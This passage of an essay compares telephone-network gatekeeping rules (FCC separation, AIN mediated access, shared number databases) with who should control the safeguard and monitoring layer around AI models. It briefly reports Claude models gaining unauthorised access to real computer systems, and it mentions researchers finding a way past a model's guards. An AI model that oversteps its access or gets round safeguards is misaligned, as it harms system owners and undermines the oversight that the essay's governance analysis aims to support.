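Redmond and Wade say the manufacturers' slowness "could charitably be regarded as tardiness". They give the operators' side of the story and do not measure how long any service was delayed. Some of the delay may have been innocent, since switch programs were enormous and every change needed testing. But the operators had a good case even without proof of bad faith, because a supplier with a competing product has a reason to delay, and its customer can't easily tell deliberate delay from ordinary delay.

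### When the telephone companies were the gatekeepers

Other firms had the same complaint about the telephone companies. A firm that wanted to sell voicemail, for example, needed lines from the local telephone company, which might want to sell voicemail too. American regulators called such services "enhanced" because they added computer processing to an ordinary connection.

In 1980 the FCC required AT&T to sell enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary. The FCC feared that AT&T would give rivals worse access to the network and hide the costs of enhanced services in the regulated price of ordinary calls. The subsidiary had to have its own officers, accounts and technicians, and it had to obtain its lines on published terms. Neither side could write software for the other. When AT&T gave the subsidiary information about certain new services or changes to the network, it had to give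 the public the same information. The FCC extended the separation to the regional Bell companies in late 1983.

Separation was expensive because the companies had to duplicate staff and equipment, and it kept some services from reaching the market. In June 1986 the FCC replaced it with rules on equal access and accounting. A federal appeals court accepted that separation had these drawbacks and that the access rules could prevent discrimination, but it overturned the change because the FCC had not shown that accounting rules would stop companies from shifting costs. In December 1990 the FCC proposed replacing separation again, this time with stricter rules.

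The Advanced Intelligent Network (AIN) made access a harder problem because outside firms now wanted to direct calls inside the telephone companies' switches. In August 1993 the FCC proposed that local companies with at least $100 million in annual regulated revenue give outsiders "mediated access" to their AINs. Mediation meant placing functions between the outsider and the network, such as checking who had sent an instruction, screening it and limiting traffic.

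The Network Reliability Council found in 1996 that the industry still disagreed about how much mediation was necessary. Local telephone companies argued that AIN was not designed for outsiders and needed more mediation before outside firms could connect. Those firms replied that the network already provided much of it, so they could start without any more. Each position served the side that held it, because extra mediation would delay competitors, while going without it would leave the telephone company to deal with any outage. The local companies' concern was still reasonable, because one faulty service with a switch-wide trigger could do a lot of damage.

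The industry had also not decided who would assign triggers and keep the records, or whether an outside firm could set one for its own customer in a telephone company's switch. Without a trigger, the switch would never query the firm's control point, even if the control point worked properly.

The Council's team agreed in principle that the industry should avoid unnecessary delay, but it could not agree on a solution and had not examined any of the options in depth. It recommended more work in industry forums. Most of the team's members came from telephone companies, Bellcore or manufacturers, so the firms that wanted access seem to have had little say.

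### What the regulator decided

The 1993 proposal appears to have stalled. An FCC schedule with entries up to late 1997 gives no timetable or status for the Intelligent Network proceeding. In August 1996, the FCC instead used its new powers under that year's Telecommunications Act to order the established local companies to let competing telephone companies use the AIN platform. It confirmed the order in 1999.

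The platform included the tools for designing and testing a service, the system for loading it and the control point that ran it. Competitors were entitled to the same access as its owner. If the two sides could not agree on mediation, state regulators would decide whether it was necessary and whether it would protect the network against misuse.

The owner did not have to share the services it had written, such as Ameritech's Privacy Manager, which screened telemarketing calls. The FCC reasoned that a competitor could use the platform to write its own version, and that forcing Ameritech to share the software would weaken its incentive to invent new services.

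A company called Low Tech Designs also asked for the right to use the triggers and to connect outside firms' own control points to the local companies' networks. The FCC declined both requests in 1999 because it had too little evidence that either was technically feasible. So a competitor could write a service, but it had no federal right to run it on its own control point or to demand a particular trigger.

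According to FindLaw's *The FCC'S UNE Triennial Review Order*, new rules in 2003 reserved even the right to use the databases for competitors that also rented the established company's switching. Competitors that had invested in their own switches no longer qualified.

### Why the shared number databases lasted

Freephone numbers did better. All local telephone companies had to convert to database lookups for 800 numbers on 1 May 1993 (Federal Register, 1996). Somos now administers the central database.

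The 1996 Act took a similar approach to telephone numbers in general. It required the FCC to appoint impartial administrators and all carriers to share the cost on terms that favoured none of them. Local companies also had to offer number portability, which lets customers keep their numbers when they change company. A ported number no longer identifies the customer's switch, so the network has to look it up in an outside database.

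These arrangements probably lasted because carriers needed them and had little to fight over. The law made every carrier take part, so none could gain by staying out. A carrier that ignored the portability database would send its own customers' calls to the wrong switch, and those customers would soon complain. It was also much easier to be impartial when the job was to record which company serves each number, which is a matter of fact, whereas two engineers could honestly disagree about whether an outsider's service was safe to run.

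Caller names had no such administrator. According to the 1999 order, the established companies were the only source of this information, so a competitor with its own switches needed their database to offer caller ID. The FCC therefore ordered the established companies to share it.

### Four conditions for real control

In these cases, an outsider could own the computer that held the rules and still control very little. An owner has real control of a layer only if it can

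1. set the triggers, so that it decides which events lead to a query;
2. receive enough information to judge each query;
3. change its rules without the consent of whoever owns the switch or the model;
4. find out when a query should have reached it but did not.

A telephone operator with its own control point met most of these conditions, but it could use only the triggers that manufacturers had built, and it often learned of failures from complaints. Low Tech Designs would not have met the first condition. The number administrators meet that condition because carriers have to do the lookup, and people usually notice a skipped lookup because the call goes wrong.

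The table applies the same conditions to four possible owners of an AI system's outside layer.

| Owner | Sets the triggers | Receives enough information | Changes the rules alone | Learns of skipped checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes, on its own servers | Text and activations, but little about the user | Yes | Only on its own servers |
| Deploying company | Yes, in its own harness | Its own records, but usually no activations | Yes, for its own checks | Yes, if its logs are complete |
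| Independent firm | Only where a client installs them | Whatever the client sends | Yes, if the contract allows | Only if the client shares its logs |
| Public body | Only through law or agreement | Usually test access without live traffic | Only for a layer that it runs itself | Only through reports or inspections |

### The developer

The developer comes out best in the table because it also owns the model, but that ownership is also the main objection to leaving the layer in its hands. Anthropic sells access to its models to Cognition, which makes autonomous coding agents, and also sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. Cognition is therefore buying from a competitor, much like a telephone operator whose switch supplier also sold private exchanges. There is no sign that Anthropic has used its guards to hinder Cognition, but Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI research shows that a developer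 can use its safeguards to limit work that resembles its own.

Anthropic's record also contains evidence that a developer will not always put sales before safety. It deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and made this safety margin much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the release by moving staff from other teams.

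Users were the ones inconvenienced by the false alarms. Anthropic expected to frustrate biologists, and accepted this because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic explains that blocking that one subject also let it release the model for other uses, so in this case caution helped sales. It may not when a competitor offers a similar model with fewer blocks.

A miss mostly hurts people who have no contract with the developer, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers a criminal has attacked. The developer may lose its reputation or, as in June, its permission to sell the model. The developer also knows too little about its customers' businesses to tell easily whether a payment is going to the usual supplier, or whether the person using an employee's account is that employee.

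### The company that deploys the model

Anthropic has begun to share part of the layer with large customers, after a disagreement about data retention. Starting with Fable 5, it kept customers' data for 30 days, because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. For example, someone with a stolen key may send requests that each look ordinary.

Many regulated companies found this hard to accept. They objected to who would do the review, not to the review itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Strict rules govern who may read privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and these companies already had staff cleared to read them.

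On 1 September 2026, a date given in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic announced a new arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It worked on the design with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the work is divided:

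- The customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
- Automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks.
- Any warning goes directly to the customer, whose staff investigate it. No Anthropic employee has to read the data.

Anthropic does not charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy the month before.

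One customer quoted in the announcement says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Customers therefore gain most on the second and fourth conditions. They hold the logs, so they could run their own monitor on them to look for misuse that Anthropic's systems missed. They gain much less control over the rules. Anthropic describes no way for a customer to change what the detection looks for, and customers still have to accept the monitoring.

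Sending a warning to the customer is useful if a thief or a rogue employee is misusing the model, but useless if the company's managers are. Misuse by managers is unlikely at a large bank, and the arrangement may include exceptions for such cases. One group that took part says it helped define when a human may look at the data.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic argued that nobody can effectively detect misuse across many sessions without stored data, so detection for these customers was presumably weaker during that period.

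A deploying company has much fuller control over an agent's actions. It can put a transfer limit in its own harness without consulting Anthropic, and change it the same day. It also has good reason to get that limit right, because it loses money if the limit blocks a genuine payment or lets a fraudulent one through. It has less reason to pay for a strict guard against cyberattacks on other companies.

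Cloud companies are in between. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude and can store customers' logs under the new arrangement. They can also be capable critics. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the way past Fable 5's guards that led to the June suspension. But a cloud company earns money when customers use the models it hosts, and it may know little more than the developer about whether a particular payment is genuine.

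### An independent firm

An independent firm could run a guard that works with many developers' models. It would be better placed than Low Tech Designs was, because a company that controls its own harness can send queries to any guard it likes. A firm with many clients might also recognise an attack it had already seen used against another developer's model.

An outside guard maker would still depend on the developer for the activations that a probe needs. Under a rule modeled on the FCC's old disclosure rule, a developer that gives its own guard team access to activations could be required to offer outside guard makers the same access. Developers would probably object that this might help competitors copy their models. The dispute could easily resemble the one over mediation, with developers asking for more protection before they grant access and outside firms saying that they can start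 now.

The firm also has some incentive to be lenient. Its clients would notice false alarms every day and misses only rarely, so it could lose business by being strict. A contract might make it pay for some misses, but a small firm could not cover the damage from a major attack.

So far, independent organisations have more often been reviewers than owners of the layer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It planned to work on an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can report what went wrong and recommend changes, but Anthropic decides whether to make them.

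### A public body

In June, the American government had no direct way to adjust a guard on Fable 5. It restricted access to the whole model instead, and Anthropic withdrew the model. Anthropic said the order did not specify the government's concern, but it understood the concern to be a way of bypassing the safeguards. An owner of the layer could have changed the relevant rule and left the rest of the model running.

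Anthropic has worked with American and British government institutes that test its safeguards, and after the June episode it promised American agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Testing helps these bodies find weaknesses before release, but it does not let them monitor live use.

A public body would probably be too strict as an owner, because people would blame it for a disaster, while its false alarms would hurt biologists and programmers. It would also have to receive private conversations to judge live requests, and companies that did not want Anthropic's staff to read their documents would hardly prefer government staff.

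As with the telephone number databases, an impartial administrator could do a narrower job and keep one register of verified people, with all developers sharing the cost. Currently, each developer checks for itself whether a customer is, say, a professional biologist before giving that person looser rules. With a shared register, a biologist could move to another developer's model without applying again, much as a telephone customer can keep a number when changing carriers. The developers would first have to agree on what verification requires.

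A register of verified biologists would share one of the freephone database's strengths. If a developer failed to consult it, the biologists would find their work blocked and complain. A register of banned users would be more like call barring, because a skipped lookup would let a banned person in, and that person would have no reason to report it.

### Who pays for a stricter guard

The people who control the guard are often not the ones who bear the costs of its mistakes, which affects how strict an owner will want it to be. Suppose that, in every 10,000 tasks, a stricter setting would stop 5 more harmful actions but also block 500 more harmless tasks. Each false alarm costs the deploying company 2 dollars. Each harmful action does 1,000 dollars of damage, of which the company bears 100 and outsiders 900.

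The stricter setting prevents 5,000 dollars of damage in total and costs 1,000, so it is worth having. But the company would choose the looser setting, because it pays the whole 1,000 dollars and saves only 500 of its own money. A public body that cared only about the damage would choose the stricter setting even if it blocked 5,000 harmless tasks and cost 10,000 dollars.

Giving one owner complete control can make the layer worse. It seems better to divide the rules by who would be harmed if the layer missed something. A deploying company can set the limits on its own payments and files. It should not be able to loosen the guards against weapons or cyberattacks on its own, because most of the victims would be other people. For now, those guards will probably stay with the developer, which has the staff and access to the model's activations, so outside checks on the developer matter more.

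### Auditing a layer that someone else owns

An auditor examines the layer and reports on it, but does not decide what it blocks. FCC accounting rules required American telephone companies to hire independent accountants in this kind of role, to judge whether the companies had divided their costs between regulated and unregulated services according to their approved manuals. The accountants could identify a misallocated cost, but only the FCC could keep it out of customers' bills. The FCC also used audits by its own staff and compared the companies' figures with one another. In its 1989 and 1990 reviews, FCC staff disallowed about $214 million of charges.

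An auditor of an AI guard would likewise leave the decisions to the guard's owner. A yearly audit would also be slow compared with how often guards can change. Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's guards in under three weeks, so a developer may replace a guard before an auditor has finished testing it. The auditor should therefore also examine how the developer tests and approves each update. The auditor should not be a firm that sold the developer its guard, because it would be judging its own work.

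An auditor can be especially useful for the fourth condition, detecting when nobody consulted the layer. Suppose a bank's records show that an agent made 10,000 payments last year, but the payment check's log contains only 9,940 of them. The auditor can find the 60 unchecked payments without knowing how the guard makes its decisions. But the auditor needs both sets of records, and the payment records have to come from the bank, because a harness that skipped the check may also have failed to log the payment.
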